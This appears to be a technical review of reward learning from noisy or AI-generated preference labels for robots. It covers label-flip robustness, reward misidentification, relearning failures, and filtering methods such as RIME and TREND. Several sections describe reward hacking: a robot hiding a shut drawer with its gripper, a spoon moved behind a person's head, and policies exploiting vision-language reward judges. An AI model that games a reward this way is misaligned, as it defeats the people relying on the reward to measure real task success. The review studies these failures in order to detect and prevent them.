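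Their lemma assumes that both error rates are below one half, but one of them is 71%. This makes no difference if the segments are shown in random order, because only the average of the two rates determines which segment gets more labels. But if the order is fixed, for example with the more recent segment always second, 71% of the labels are wrong whenever the older segment is better. The reward model then learns to favour whatever recent segments have in common.

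Randomising the order does not recover the lost information. Under the rule for uniform flips, labels with a 40% error rate must be 25 times as numerous as error-free labels to be equally informative. On the window task, where Ovis2 was wrong on about 45% of pairs of different images, the factor is about 90.

These factors are only a guide, because order bias affects some pairs more than others. On the button task, Ovis2 chose the first image 1,906 times, so it could have preferred the same image in both orders on at most 1,906 of the 4,950 pairs. On the other 3,000 or more, its two answers cancelled out. Müller and Kudenko note that such contradictions pull the learned values towards zero. This matters little if the cancelled pairs are near-ties, but if they include a shut drawer and an open one, the reward model has to infer the difference in value from other pairs.

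### Loss functions that uniform flips do not distort

Cross-entropy is not the only way to fit a reward to comparisons. Let z be the fitted gap in favour of the segment that is truly better, and ℓ(z) the loss when the label is right. A flipped label has the loss ℓ(−z), so the average loss with uniform flips is

(1 − e)ℓ(z) + eℓ(−z) = (1 − 2e)ℓ(z) + e[ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z)]

The first term is the error-free loss on a smaller scale, and the second causes the compression. With cross-entropy, flips penalize large gaps because ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) grows with the size of the gap, to about 3.1 at a gap of 3.

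A *symmetric loss* is one for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is the same for every z. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(z)), is one example. With a symmetric loss, the term that flipped labels add to the average loss is constant, so the same reward minimises the average loss with or without flips. Nishimori and colleagues combined this property with their lemma on unequal error rates to prove that symmetric losses preserve the order of rewards under both kinds of noise.

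Symmetric losses also change how strongly a single wrong label affects training. When the reward model already ranks a pair correctly, a flipped label produces a larger gradient under cross-entropy than the correct label would, whereas the two gradients are the same size under the sigmoid loss, which is symmetric.

To check the theory, the researchers used pairs of images of handwritten digits, with the digit as the true reward. They drew 10,000 training labels from the Bradley-Terry model and flipped some of them. The table gives the percentage of new pairs on which the reward model gave the larger digit a higher reward:

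| Labels flipped | Cross-entropy | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8 | 91.2 |
| 10% | 80.8 | 88.9 |
| 20% | 73.9 | 85.6 |
| 30% | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| 40% | 58.3 | 68.8 |

The cross-entropy results are much worse than the formula for uniform flips suggests. With unlimited labels, the learned reward should keep the correct order even when 40% of the labels are flipped, but the reward model did little better than guessing. The network trained on the same 10,000 pairs 100 times, so it probably memorised many of the flipped labels.

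A symmetric loss recovers the order of the rewards but not the size of the gaps between them, so it does not help a robot choose between a slow pull and a jerk. The proof also assumes unlimited data and errors that do not depend on the items' content. Nishimori and colleagues point out that real errors do depend on content, for instance because similar items are harder to tell apart.

Another approach keeps cross-entropy but corrects it:

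corrected loss = [(1 − e)ℓ(z) − eℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2e)

Averaged over the flips, this equals the error-free loss, so in principle it recovers the gaps as well as the order. But it requires knowing the flip rate e. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), which analyses this kind of correction for chatbots, assumes the rate is known and suggests finding it in practice by cross-validation, testing several values on held-out data. Dividing by 1 − 2e also makes each label count for more. At 40% flips, the two terms have weights of 3 and −2, so the loss varies widely from label to label, and training again needs many more labels.

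### Errors that all point the same way

When labels are flipped at random, or when the labeler favors one position but the segments are shown in random order, the better segment in any given pair still tends to collect more labels. An error that depends on what the images show can change this while hardly affecting the error rate.

Suppose 95% of the pairs compare an open drawer with a half-open one, and the labeller gets all of them right. The other 5% compare an open drawer with a shut one that the gripper hides from the camera. The labeller mistakes the hidden drawer for a fully open one and prefers it every time. The reward model learns to rank the hidden drawer highest, followed by the open one and then the half-open one. A robot that maximises this reward will therefore hold its gripper in front of the drawer.

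The error rate is 5%. If the same share of labels had flipped at random, the open drawer would still have ranked highest, and fitted gaps could have reached 2.9. When the errors are systematic, even a rate of 0.1% could produce the same wrong ranking, because no other label contradicts the wrong ones. More labels of the same kind would only increase the reward model's confidence in that ranking.

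The learned reward depends on the error rate for each kind of pair. If the labeller prefers the hidden drawer 60% of the time, the fitted gap is 0.41 in favour of hiding, even though the overall error rate is only 3%. At 40%, the gap is the same size but favours the open drawer.

Comparing the hidden drawer with a different alternative can expose the error. Suppose half of the problem pairs instead compare it with a half-open drawer, and the labeller correctly prefers the half-open one. The labels now form a cycle, with open preferred to half-open, half-open to hidden, and hidden to open. The best-fitting reward puts the hidden drawer midway between the other two, and opening the drawer is again the best behaviour. This works only if the labeller does not repeat its mistake in the new pairs, and a labeller that confidently classifies the hidden drawer as open probably would repeat it.

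The AI labels were about equally accurate across tasks, but correct labels would have helped PLARE much more on some tasks than on others. Differences in the kind of error may also explain this, though the accuracy figures alone are not enough to confirm it.

### Wrong assumptions about the labeller

Fitting a reward requires an assumption about how the labeller's choices depend on the true reward. Flips and hidden drawers are two ways the Bradley-Terry assumption can fail. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how wrong the inferred reward can be when such an assumption is only slightly wrong. Their theorems cover demonstrations, where a robot infers the reward from a person's actions, so they do not automatically apply to comparisons.

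Their first result is that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of a person can make the inferred reward badly wrong. This holds for any task with continuous actions, any set of recorded actions and any assumed model. There is always a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by as little as one likes, in every state and for every reward, but for whom the squared error of the inferred reward is more than half the largest squared distance between any two rewards under consideration.

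The proof changes the person's behaviour only near the recorded actions. In the simplest example, the reward depends on one number between 0 and 1, and the data contain one action. The imagined person behaves as the model assumes unless the number is below 0.001, when they become vastly more likely to choose an action within a tiny interval around the recorded one. This interval can be so narrow that the person's overall behaviour barely changes. Someone who knew about this quirk would take the recorded action as strong evidence that the number is below 0.001, but someone using the assumed model would miss that evidence entirely.

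Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because the quirk has to match the data exactly. Their second result gives a condition that rules it out. The logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards everywhere as a function of the reward's parameters, by at least some constant c. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as a parameter rises, it can't become more attractive again. In that case,

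expected squared error of the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the model and the person

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The average covers the states the person visits. If the divergence halves, so does the bound.

In simulations, the researchers gave the demonstrator false beliefs about how the world works or made it too short-sighted. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and found that players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. In every test, a more accurate model of the demonstrator led to a more accurate reward, and the researchers saw no sign of the worst case.

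How reassuring this is for AI labels depends on c. For comparisons, a similar constant would depend on how much information the pairs give about each part of the reward. In the drawer example, only 5% of the pairs give any information about the hidden drawer, so a mismatch that is small on average can still produce a large error in that part of the reward. Neural-network reward models generally do not meet the curvature condition.

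Chan and colleagues add that identifying the kind of bias matters more than measuring it exactly. In their simulations, a robot that knew the demonstrator was short-sighted, but misjudged how much, often inferred the reward better than one that treated the behaviour as randomly noisy. Even a robot that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness did better than one that assumed noise.

Biased behaviour can also reveal more about a person's reward than perfect behaviour does. In one driving task with four possible rewards, a far-sighted driver merged in much the same way under all of them, so the robot learned almost nothing about which reward the driver had. A short-sighted driver left the road to overtake when the reward put enough weight on speed, which gave the robot some information about the reward.

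A reward model could account for order bias in the same way, by adding a constant b to the gap when predicting whether the labeller will choose the first image. If all pairs in the button task had the same true gap and the errors were random, error rates of 71% and 9% would correspond to a gap of 0.71 between the images and an advantage of 1.6 for the second position. Averaging the two orders would give a gap of only 0.41. Treating a known bias as noise therefore discards information, though these figures are only illustrative because real pairs differ in difficulty.

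### Labels altered on purpose

The worst case for a given error rate is an opponent who inspects all the data and changes the labels that will do the most damage. A guarantee that holds against such an opponent also holds for any accidental errors in the same number of labels.

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove guarantees for a fixed set of recorded attempts in which an opponent may alter a share ε of the pairs, changing the recorded behaviour as well as the labels. Their method alternates between choosing the share 1 − ε of the labels that the current reward explains best and refitting the reward to them. In most versions, it then looks for a policy that does well even under an unfavourable reward among those that fit the data about equally well.

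How much true return the policy can lose depends on how well the recordings cover the possible behaviours:

| What the recordings cover | How the possible loss grows with ε | Cut in ε that halves the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between attempts in every direction | Almost in proportion to ε | About 2 times |
| The average behaviour of a good policy, in a strong sense | √ε | 4 times |
| The directions in which a good policy differs from the recordings | ε to the power ¼ | 16 times |

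These bounds show how the damage grows but don't predict its size on a real robot. They assume that the reward and the task's dynamics are linear in a known list of features, whereas a reward model is usually a neural network. The bound in the first row also grows with the cube of the number of steps, and that cube is 125 million for the 500-step attempts common in Meta-World. The other two bounds grow with at most the square.

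*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proves similar guarantees for training a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It also discards suspicious labels, and it splits the remaining error into the harm from wrong labels it keeps and the harm from good labels it discards. Its guarantees hold only for log-linear policies, a simple class in which the logarithm of each answer's probability is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of features.

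The strongest guarantee from Mandal and colleagues does not apply to the hidden drawer. It requires the recordings' coverage of every direction to be at least five times the share of corrupted pairs. The hidden drawer appears in only 5% of the pairs, and all of those have wrong labels. Discarding the labels that fit worst would not help, because the wrong labels fit perfectly.

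## Why a reward that passes its tests can still mislead the robot

In the hidden-drawer example, the reward model fits every label, including the wrong ones. It would also agree almost perfectly with held-out answers from the same labeller, yet the robot would still learn to hold its gripper in front of the drawer. Tien and colleagues use the term *reward misidentification* for cases where the learned reward predicts held-out labels well but a policy that maximises it does badly under the reference reward. Their experiments show that this can happen even when every label is correct.

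### Telling misidentification from other failures

A robot can also fail for reasons that need a different remedy:

| Failure | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| Overfitting | The reward model predicts its training labels well and held-out labels badly |
| Failed policy training | The learned reward gives a known good policy a higher total than the policy trained on it |
| Reward misidentification | The learned reward predicts held-out labels well, but gives the bad policy the higher total |
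| Goal misgeneralisation | The reward is correct throughout training, but the policy aims for something else in new settings |

Tien and colleagues found a case of failed policy training on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. A policy trained on the learned reward earned only about a third as much reference reward as one trained on the reference reward itself. But the learned reward ranked the two policies correctly, giving the better one a total of 816 and the worse one 191. More careful training might therefore have closed the gap, whereas more training on a misidentified reward only brings the robot closer to the wrong behaviour.

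Goal misgeneralisation is a fault in the policy, not the reward, so better labels would not help. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) gives the example of the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right during training. An agent that is correctly rewarded for collecting the coin may learn to run right instead.

### Accurate rewards and failing robots

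Tien and colleagues studied three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target with its tip. In Feeding, a robot arm brings food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, the researchers ran an expert policy with anywhere from none to all of its actions replaced by random ones. This gave them 324 attempts. A program compared every pair of attempts under the reference reward, which produced 52,326 correct labels.

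In the last two columns, the first number is for the policy trained on the learned reward and the second is for a policy trained on the reference reward:

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Total under the learned reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | 1% / 97% |

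The learned reward gave the worse policy the higher total on all three tasks, which rules out failed policy training.

In Feeding, the reward model had learned to reward reducing the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. Let d be how many centimetres the spoon is in front of the mouth. The robot nearly always approached from the front, where d is positive, so the rewards −d and −|d| are almost always equal on the recorded attempts. But if the spoon is 20 cm behind the mouth, d is −20, so −|d| is −20 while −d is +20, higher than the 0 it gives for reaching the mouth. The robot therefore learned to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

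The accuracy test could not reveal this error because its 1,770 pairs came from 60 new attempts by the same partly random expert, and so had the same gap as the training data. The number of labels is also misleading, because the 52,326 comparisons all use the same 324 attempts and add no new behaviour.

In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. Joint speed was weakly correlated with higher reward in the recordings, and the reward model gave it a small positive weight. A spinning arm moves much faster than any arm in the recordings, so even a small weight produced a large reward. Performance improved greatly when the researchers removed joint angles and speeds from the reward model's input. The same fix did not help in Feeding, where the misleading input was the distance to the mouth, which the reward has to include.

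In experiments by Tien and colleagues, the robot still failed at the Itch Scratching task with more labels, a larger network and only relevant inputs. Its performance rose sharply when they added an input that indicated whether it had just scratched. A scratch depends on contact, movement and force together, and the researchers suspect that the network relied on simpler cues instead.

### A few wrong labels

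The same study tested B-Pref's noisy, mistaken, skipping and myopic teachers, four of its imperfect ones. The reward models' test accuracy stayed high, but the policies became much worse. With the noisy and skipping teachers, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5% that had learned from less data.

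The noisy teacher got only about 2.9% of the labels wrong, or roughly 1,500 of the 52,326. Its errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, and in theory such errors leave the ranking of policies intact if there is enough varied data to determine the reward. But with 324 attempts, many different rewards fit the labels about equally well, and 1,500 errors may be enough to change which one training produces.

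To see where the learned rewards went wrong, the researchers measured their *EPIC distance* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) from the reference reward. The calculation removes differences in overall scale and added terms of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), since neither affects which policy is best. It then measures how much the two rewards still differ over a chosen set of steps. The distance is 0 if they differ only in those two ways.

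The result depends on which steps go into the collection. For Feeding, the distances were:

| Labels | On steps from the training data | On steps the robot reached by maximising the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the reference on the training data but further from it on the steps the robot reached. These differences are small, averaged over three training runs, and come from one task and one kind of noise. A larger reward network was also closer to the reference than a smaller one on the training data (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the steps the robot reached (0.707 against 0.598).

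Noise also increased the distribution shift in Feeding, where an estimate of how far the robot's behaviour had moved from the training data rose from 4.7 to 13.2. In Reacher, the shift with noise was larger for the medium-sized dataset but slightly smaller for the large one.

### When the camera misses the food

In another Feeding experiment, the reward model had no information about the food, although the labels were still correct and took spills into account. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had full information. (The 97% is well above the 60% in the main experiment, and Tien and colleagues do not explain the difference.) A policy that also lacked information about the food but trained on the reference reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the robot could feed someone without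 observing the food, and the failure came from withholding that information from the reward model.

This fault could be detected before policy training, because the EPIC distance on the training data was 0.68, compared with 0.17 for the reward model with full information. The problem is harder to detect when the labels are made from a single camera view. If the labeller and the reward model receive the same picture, and the spilled food is outside it, the food affects neither the labels nor the reward. The reward model can then predict the labels perfectly, and held-out labels from the same camera will not reveal that anything is missing. Giving only the reward model a second camera would not help, because the labels would still not reflect the spilled food. If only the labeller had the second camera, the setup would recreate the experiment above.

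Missing views also cause errors in current models. *SOLE-R1* (2026) lists three recurring errors in models that estimate a robot's progress from video. The models miss brief events, misjudge objects that are only partly in view, and give credit for unfinished tasks when an object is near its goal or lined up with it.

### Cues that happen to go with success

Reward misidentification can occur without label errors or blind spots. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot choose between two cubes. The better segment was always the one in which the robot handled the larger cube. In the picking task, the larger cube was also always red, so it was impossible to tell from the labels whether size or colour mattered.

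An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model for this task predicted 98% of held-out labels. When the researchers swapped the colours, its accuracy fell to 54%. With camera images as input, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, meaning the reward usually favoured the small red cube over the large blue one.

For a reward model trained on two tasks at once, increasing the number of labels of the same kind from 200 to 2,000 per task raised accuracy after the swap only from 57% to 69%. Adding a reason to each label, in this case that the cube was larger, worked better. Hwang and colleagues' method represents the reason as a direction in the reward model's internal space and trains the model to account for each preference along that direction. It reached 82% accuracy with 1,000 labels and 91% with 2,000.

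Chen and colleagues built six small grid-world tasks to study this problem in fixed recordings. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. The recorded attempts go straight to the goal and stop there, so still water predicts success. A reward model that learns to reward still water will reward the agent for stopping anywhere.

Whether this happened varied between training runs. On a task with a lava barrier, standard preference learning had an average return of 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues' own method averaged 17.7, with a standard deviation of 2.0. It picks the attempts likely to reveal most about the reward and inserts each into a ranked list, then uses the list's order to label all the other pairs. Chen and colleagues kept label noise low and warn that the method may be sensitive to it.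 A single wrong answer can misplace an attempt in the list and create many wrong labels, which is a serious drawback if an AI labeller gets a third of its pairs wrong.

### Relearning failures

A reward that trains one policy well can also fail to train another. Researchers usually judge a reward from the PEBBLE loop by how well the policy trained alongside it performs. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) instead froze the finished reward and trained new policies on it from scratch. A *relearning failure* occurs when these new policies do badly under the reference reward.

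On HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues collected 2,000 comparisons per run over 50 rounds and varied how much the original policy trained between rounds. More training improved the original policy but made new policies trained on the final reward worse. With 8 million training steps in total, most of the labelled segments showed good running, and few showed the transition from bad running to good. The researchers suspect that this made the reward model a poor guide for policies early in training. The original policy had passed through that stage under earlier versions of the reward, which the new policies never trained on.

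They also tested a grid with two rooms, in which the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original policies seldom left the inner room, so the labels contained little information about the outer one. A single reward network sometimes gave outer cells a higher reward than any inner cell, and some new policies earned almost no reference reward. Averaging five networks lowered these mistakenly high rewards and eliminated the failures. The original policies did about equally well with one network or five, so their performance did not reveal the difference.

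Relearning failures matter if the reward will be used later with a different robot or a better algorithm, but not if someone needs only one policy for one setting and can then discard the reward. The learning curves published for PEBBLE and RL-VLM-F show policies trained alongside the reward, so they do not rule out relearning failures. McKinney and colleagues used simple environments, and it is unclear whether the same remedies would work on harder tasks.

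### Repairing a flawed reward

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a flawed reward that a person has written and use comparisons to correct it. Each round has three steps:

1. The program trains a policy on the current reward.
2. A labeller compares this policy's attempts with those of a *reference policy*, which might imitate a few human demonstrations.
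3. The program fits a correction, which it adds to the original reward.

The loss function discourages changes to the original reward when it already ranks a pair of attempts correctly. When the original reward ranks the pair incorrectly, the loss favours lowering the reward of the worse attempt over raising that of the better one. Without this preference, the correction can overvalue whatever the reference policy does.

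The researchers tested the method on a small grid world and on simulations of traffic, insulin treatment and pandemic policy, with labels drawn from the reference reward. It matched or beat the alternatives on all four tasks, and its policies outperformed the reference policies. A randomly initialised reference policy worked almost as well as a sensible one, which suggests that a useful comparison has to show different behaviour but not necessarily good behaviour.

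Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained new policies on the repaired rewards. These policies did nearly as well as possible on traffic, insulin and pandemic control, but performance on the insulin task eventually deteriorated when training continued for much longer than it had during the repair.

### What a proper test requires

These results suggest a stricter test than accuracy on held-out labels. The test starts by freezing the reward and training new policies on it, from several random starting points and for longer than the original policy trained. The insulin result shows why the longer training matters.

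The next step is to inspect what the robot does, because its success rate can rise even as a harmful behaviour becomes more common. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a reward from Robometer to train a simulated arm to open the middle drawer. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the arm failed and opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points.

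Robometer's accuracy had looked good before training. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But it scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, which is close to guessing. About one failure in six was of this kind, so the average mostly reflected easier cases. Reports should therefore give accuracy separately for each kind of failure.

Luo and colleagues also propose a check that needs no training. Someone sorts the initial policy's attempts by outcome and compares the average reward for each kind of failure with the average for the attempts it could replace. If a failure scores above that average, training will probably make it more common. On the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.61 and all attempts averaged 0.32. The prediction held in all nine of their studies, and the check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with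 5,040 for one training run. But the check can only detect failures that the initial policy already makes, so it would miss the spoon going behind the head if that never happened in an early attempt.

Researchers can also inspect the reward itself. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) measured which parts of an image affected the reward, then tested the resulting guesses with artificial images. In a grid world where the agent has to cover a goal block, the reward model had learned to give a reward of 1 whenever no goal block was visible, so it gave nearly full reward when the researchers deleted the block. Yet policies trained on this reward did almost as well as those trained on the true one, even in a new grid with two goals. A fault in the reward is therefore a reason to test further, but it does not prove that the robot will misbehave.

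The last step is to **label the states that the fresh policies reach**, including pairs that compare them with attempts known to be good. In the Meta-World experiments of Hwang and colleagues, a reward's accuracy outside its training data had a correlation of 0.92 with the success of policies trained with that reward. The new labels should come from a person, or at least from a different model with a different camera view, because the original labeller might repeat its errors and confirm the faulty reward.

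### Whether fresh labels correct the reward

The PEBBLE loop labels the states the robot reaches, so each new reward model may correct the mistakes of the last, and some evidence supports this. In NetHack, an AI labeller that kept judging new behaviour avoided the collapse that occurred when all the labels were collected at the start. The repair study also depends on new comparisons in every round.

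But fresh labels are not always enough, even when they are correct. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues sampled ten new attempts from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old attempts, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found two reasons why a learned reward can pass its tests and still mislead an agent. In their grid world, the agent has to water every tomato, and each tomato counts once. After 1,800 comparisons, a standard reward model had learned to reward any visit to a tomato, because longer visits and more watered tomatoes had gone together in the labels. The agent therefore stayed at a single tomato. Another method compared only attempts by its current policy, which kept heading for the same corner, so the labels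 improved the reward there but never covered the tomatoes elsewhere.

If the labeller errs systematically, new labels can reinforce the error. Suppose it always prefers a shut drawer hidden by the gripper to a visible drawer that is partly open. If 2.5% of the segments in the buffer show a hidden drawer and the program draws pairs at random, about 5% of pairs contain one hidden and one visible drawer, and all of those labels are wrong. As the robot learns to hide the drawer, the share of segments with a hidden drawer rises. When it reaches 50%, half of all new pairs have wrong labels. At 90%, 81% of pairs show two hidden drawers, and their labels contain no information about whether opening the drawer would be better.

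New labels correct the reward only if the labeller is right about most of the pairs that matter. The repair method has the same limit. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing, it does at least as well as the reference policy, but the proof assumes labels without errors. Random noise alone weakened the method in their grid world when they increased the noise until a pair previously labelled correctly 90% of the time was correct only 75% of the time.

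Experiments from 2026 suggest that AI judges do make errors that reinforce the wrong behaviour. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model judged the robot's progress throughout training, so the feedback was always current, and its yes-or-no verdicts were the only reward. On a nut-assembly task, the reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task, because the model often reported success too early. SOLE-R1 similarly reports that general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly because the robot found behaviour that raised their progress estimates without solving the task. A model built for robots can make such errors too. According to *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above the towel instead of placed on it.

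These models scored single attempts, so the results may not fully apply to comparisons. A labeller that sees the monkey above the towel side by side with the monkey on the towel may notice the difference, but only if the robot has put the monkey on the towel at least once. Nobody seems to have repeated either Tien and colleagues' tests or McKinney and colleagues' tests with preference labels from a vision-language model.

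Adding a few correct labels will not undo a systematic error. If 500 AI labels prefer the hidden drawer and a person adds 50 that prefer the open one, the fitted reward still favours hiding by 2.3. To reverse the preference, the person's labels would have to replace the AI labels on those pairs or be weighted more than ten times as heavily.

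## Methods for finding and correcting wrong labels

In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on four simulated tasks and found that it often learned poor policies when the scripted teacher flipped 10% of its labels. In two tasks, a two-legged and a four-legged robot learned to walk, with up to 2,000 labels. In the other two, a robot arm pressed a button or swept an object into a hole, with up to 20,000 labels. Later papers cite the result as evidence that a 10% error rate is enough to ruin a policy.

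Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which trains the reward model towards 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0. It barely helped on the two-legged walker with 500 labels. Smoothing softens every label by the same amount, so it doesn't separate wrong labels from right ones.

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, trained PEBBLE at several error rates. The walking tasks have a maximum return of 1,000, and the arm tasks show the success rate:

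| Task | Labels | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 500 | 877 | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| Four-legged walker | 2,000 | 620 | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| Press button | 10,000 | 100% | 93% | 22% | 18% |
| Hammer | 20,000 | 37% | 37% | 20% | 16% |

The results without flipped labels come from a separate experiment, which may have used a different number of labels. Even so, the common claim about 10% fits only the four-legged walker, whose return fell by half. Returns on the other three tasks fell little at 10% and much more at 20%. AI labellers often get 30% or more of their labels wrong, so a learner with no protection against wrong labels would do very badly if those errors were random.

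### RIME: dropping and flipping surprising labels

Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual examples. If most labels are right, a wrong label will therefore have a high loss for a while, because it contradicts the pattern. RIME uses this to sort the labels. Each time new labels arrive, the program calculates the loss of every label collected so far under the current reward model, and then does one of three things:

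1. If the loss is below a lower threshold, it keeps the label.
2. If the loss is above 3 ln 10, or about 6.9, it flips the label and uses the flipped version.
3. If the loss is in between, it leaves the label out of this update.

A loss of 6.9 means that the reward model gives the recorded answer a probability of one in a thousand. The lower threshold changes during training:

lower threshold = −ln ρ + 0.5ρ + βs

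Here ρ is the highest loss among the labels used in the last update, s is the standard deviation of the losses, and β falls from 3 to 1 as training proceeds.

The first two terms come from a short proof. Suppose every correct label has a loss of at most ρ. The reward model then gives each correct answer a probability of at least exp(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − exp(−ρ) for the wrong answer. A wrong label therefore has a loss of at least −ln(1 − exp(−ρ)), which is close to −ln ρ + 0.5ρ when ρ is small. If ρ is 0.2, wrong labels have losses of at least 1.7.

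This separates right from wrong labels only if ρ is below ln 2, or about 0.69. Above that value, some wrong labels can have lower losses than some right ones. For a correctly labelled pair, a loss below 0.69 means the reward model already favours the correct segment, so the proof guarantees separation only when the model ranks every such pair correctly. The model does not yet do this early in training, and the term βs makes the filter more lenient while the losses still vary widely.

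The threshold settled at 0.97 on the two-legged walker, which corresponds to a probability of 38%, and at 0.71 on the button task, which corresponds to 49%. By the end of training on the button task, RIME was therefore discarding almost every label that disagreed with its reward model.

Because the filter relies heavily on the reward model's early predictions, Cheng and colleagues also train the model before the first label arrives. During PEBBLE's exploration phase, the reward model learns to predict the internal reward for reaching unfamiliar states. This reward is unrelated to the task, but learning to predict it gives the filter a better starting point than random weights. On the two-legged walker with 30% of labels flipped, the thresholds alone raised the return from 431 to 457, the early training alone raised it to 483, and the two together raised it to 741.

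Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with simpler remedies, again with 30% flips:

| Method | Two-legged walker | Four-legged walker | Press button | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22.0% | 8.6% |
| With label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 27.8% | 4.2% |
| With mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71.2% | 17.8% |
| Dropping the highest-loss labels | 572 | 295 | 74.1% | 37.6% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80.0% | 58.5% |

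Dropping the labels with the highest losses did nearly as well as RIME on two tasks. But the researchers had set this method to drop up to 30% of the labels, the same share they had flipped. With real labels, nobody knows that share in advance, and RIME's thresholds do not require it.

Up to a constant factor, the mean absolute error is one minus the probability that the reward model assigns to the label. For comparisons it is the same as the sigmoid loss, so in theory uniform label flips do not change which reward minimises it. Training with this loss helped a lot on the button task but hardly at all on the two-legged walker.

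RIME's success also depended on having more labels. A filter that discards labels can do harm when there are too few to begin with. For error rates of 20% or more, the main experiments used twice as many labels, and for the hammer task at 30% they used 80,000 instead of 20,000. With the smaller budgets from the first table and 30% flips, RIME scored 117 on the four-legged walker and succeeded at hammering 1.8% of the time. Unprotected PEBBLE did slightly better on the walker, at 125, and much better at hammering, at 16%.

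Adding labels helped less as the error rate rose. With 45% of labels flipped on the two-legged walker, RIME's return was 164 with 1,000 labels and only 313 with 10,000. This is consistent with the formula for uniform flips, which makes each label at that error rate worth about a hundredth of an error-free one.

RIME did surprisingly well with labels from people. Five students with no background in robotics each gave 100 labels to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. They labelled clips from RIME and PEBBLE in a shuffled order, without knowing which method each clip came from. Their labels disagreed with an expert-written reward on nearly 40% of pairs, yet the robot learned to do several backflips in a row with RIME, which clearly outperformed PEBBLE. When 40% of labels were flipped at random, RIME had struggled even with ten times as many labels. The students probably made most of their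 errors on close pairs, where errors do less damage, and some may only have been disagreements with the expert's formula.

### TREND: three reward models instead of one

A reward model that picks its own training labels can reinforce its own mistakes. If it wrongly discards a label, the next version has less reason to accept similar ones. TREND, the method of Huang and colleagues, therefore separates selection from learning. It trains three reward models at once, with different starting weights and the data in different orders. For each batch of labels:

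1. The program ranks the pairs by their loss under the first model and passes the 60% with the lowest losses to the second model for training.
2. It uses the second model's losses in the same way to choose pairs for the third.
3. It uses the third model's losses to choose pairs for the first.

On the hammer task with 40% of labels flipped, this exchange led to a higher success rate than training each model on its own lowest-loss pairs, and both did better than no filtering.

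The exchange also improved the labels. When 40% of labels were flipped, about 80% of the labels that reached training were correct. Out of 100 labels, 60 of them correct, the filter therefore kept about 48 correct and 12 wrong. If the remaining errors were random, these 60 labels would be as useful as about 22 error-free ones, compared with only four for the original 100. The true gain is probably smaller, because the remaining errors are the ones that fit the reward models' predictions.

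TREND also uses a few demonstrations: one for pressing the button, two for opening the drawer and three for hammering. The policy first learns to imitate them, which replaces PEBBLE's exploration phase. During later training, TREND keeps mixing them into the policy's data, reducing their share from 50% to 25%, and penalises the policy for departing from the demonstrated actions.

With 40% of labels flipped, TREND succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three tasks. On the button task, PEBBLE failed completely, the three-model filter alone reached about 40% success, and adding one demonstration raised this to about 90%. Giving PEBBLE the same demonstration without the filter helped much less. RIME also did worse than TREND when given the same demonstrations, so the demonstrations alone do not explain TREND's success.

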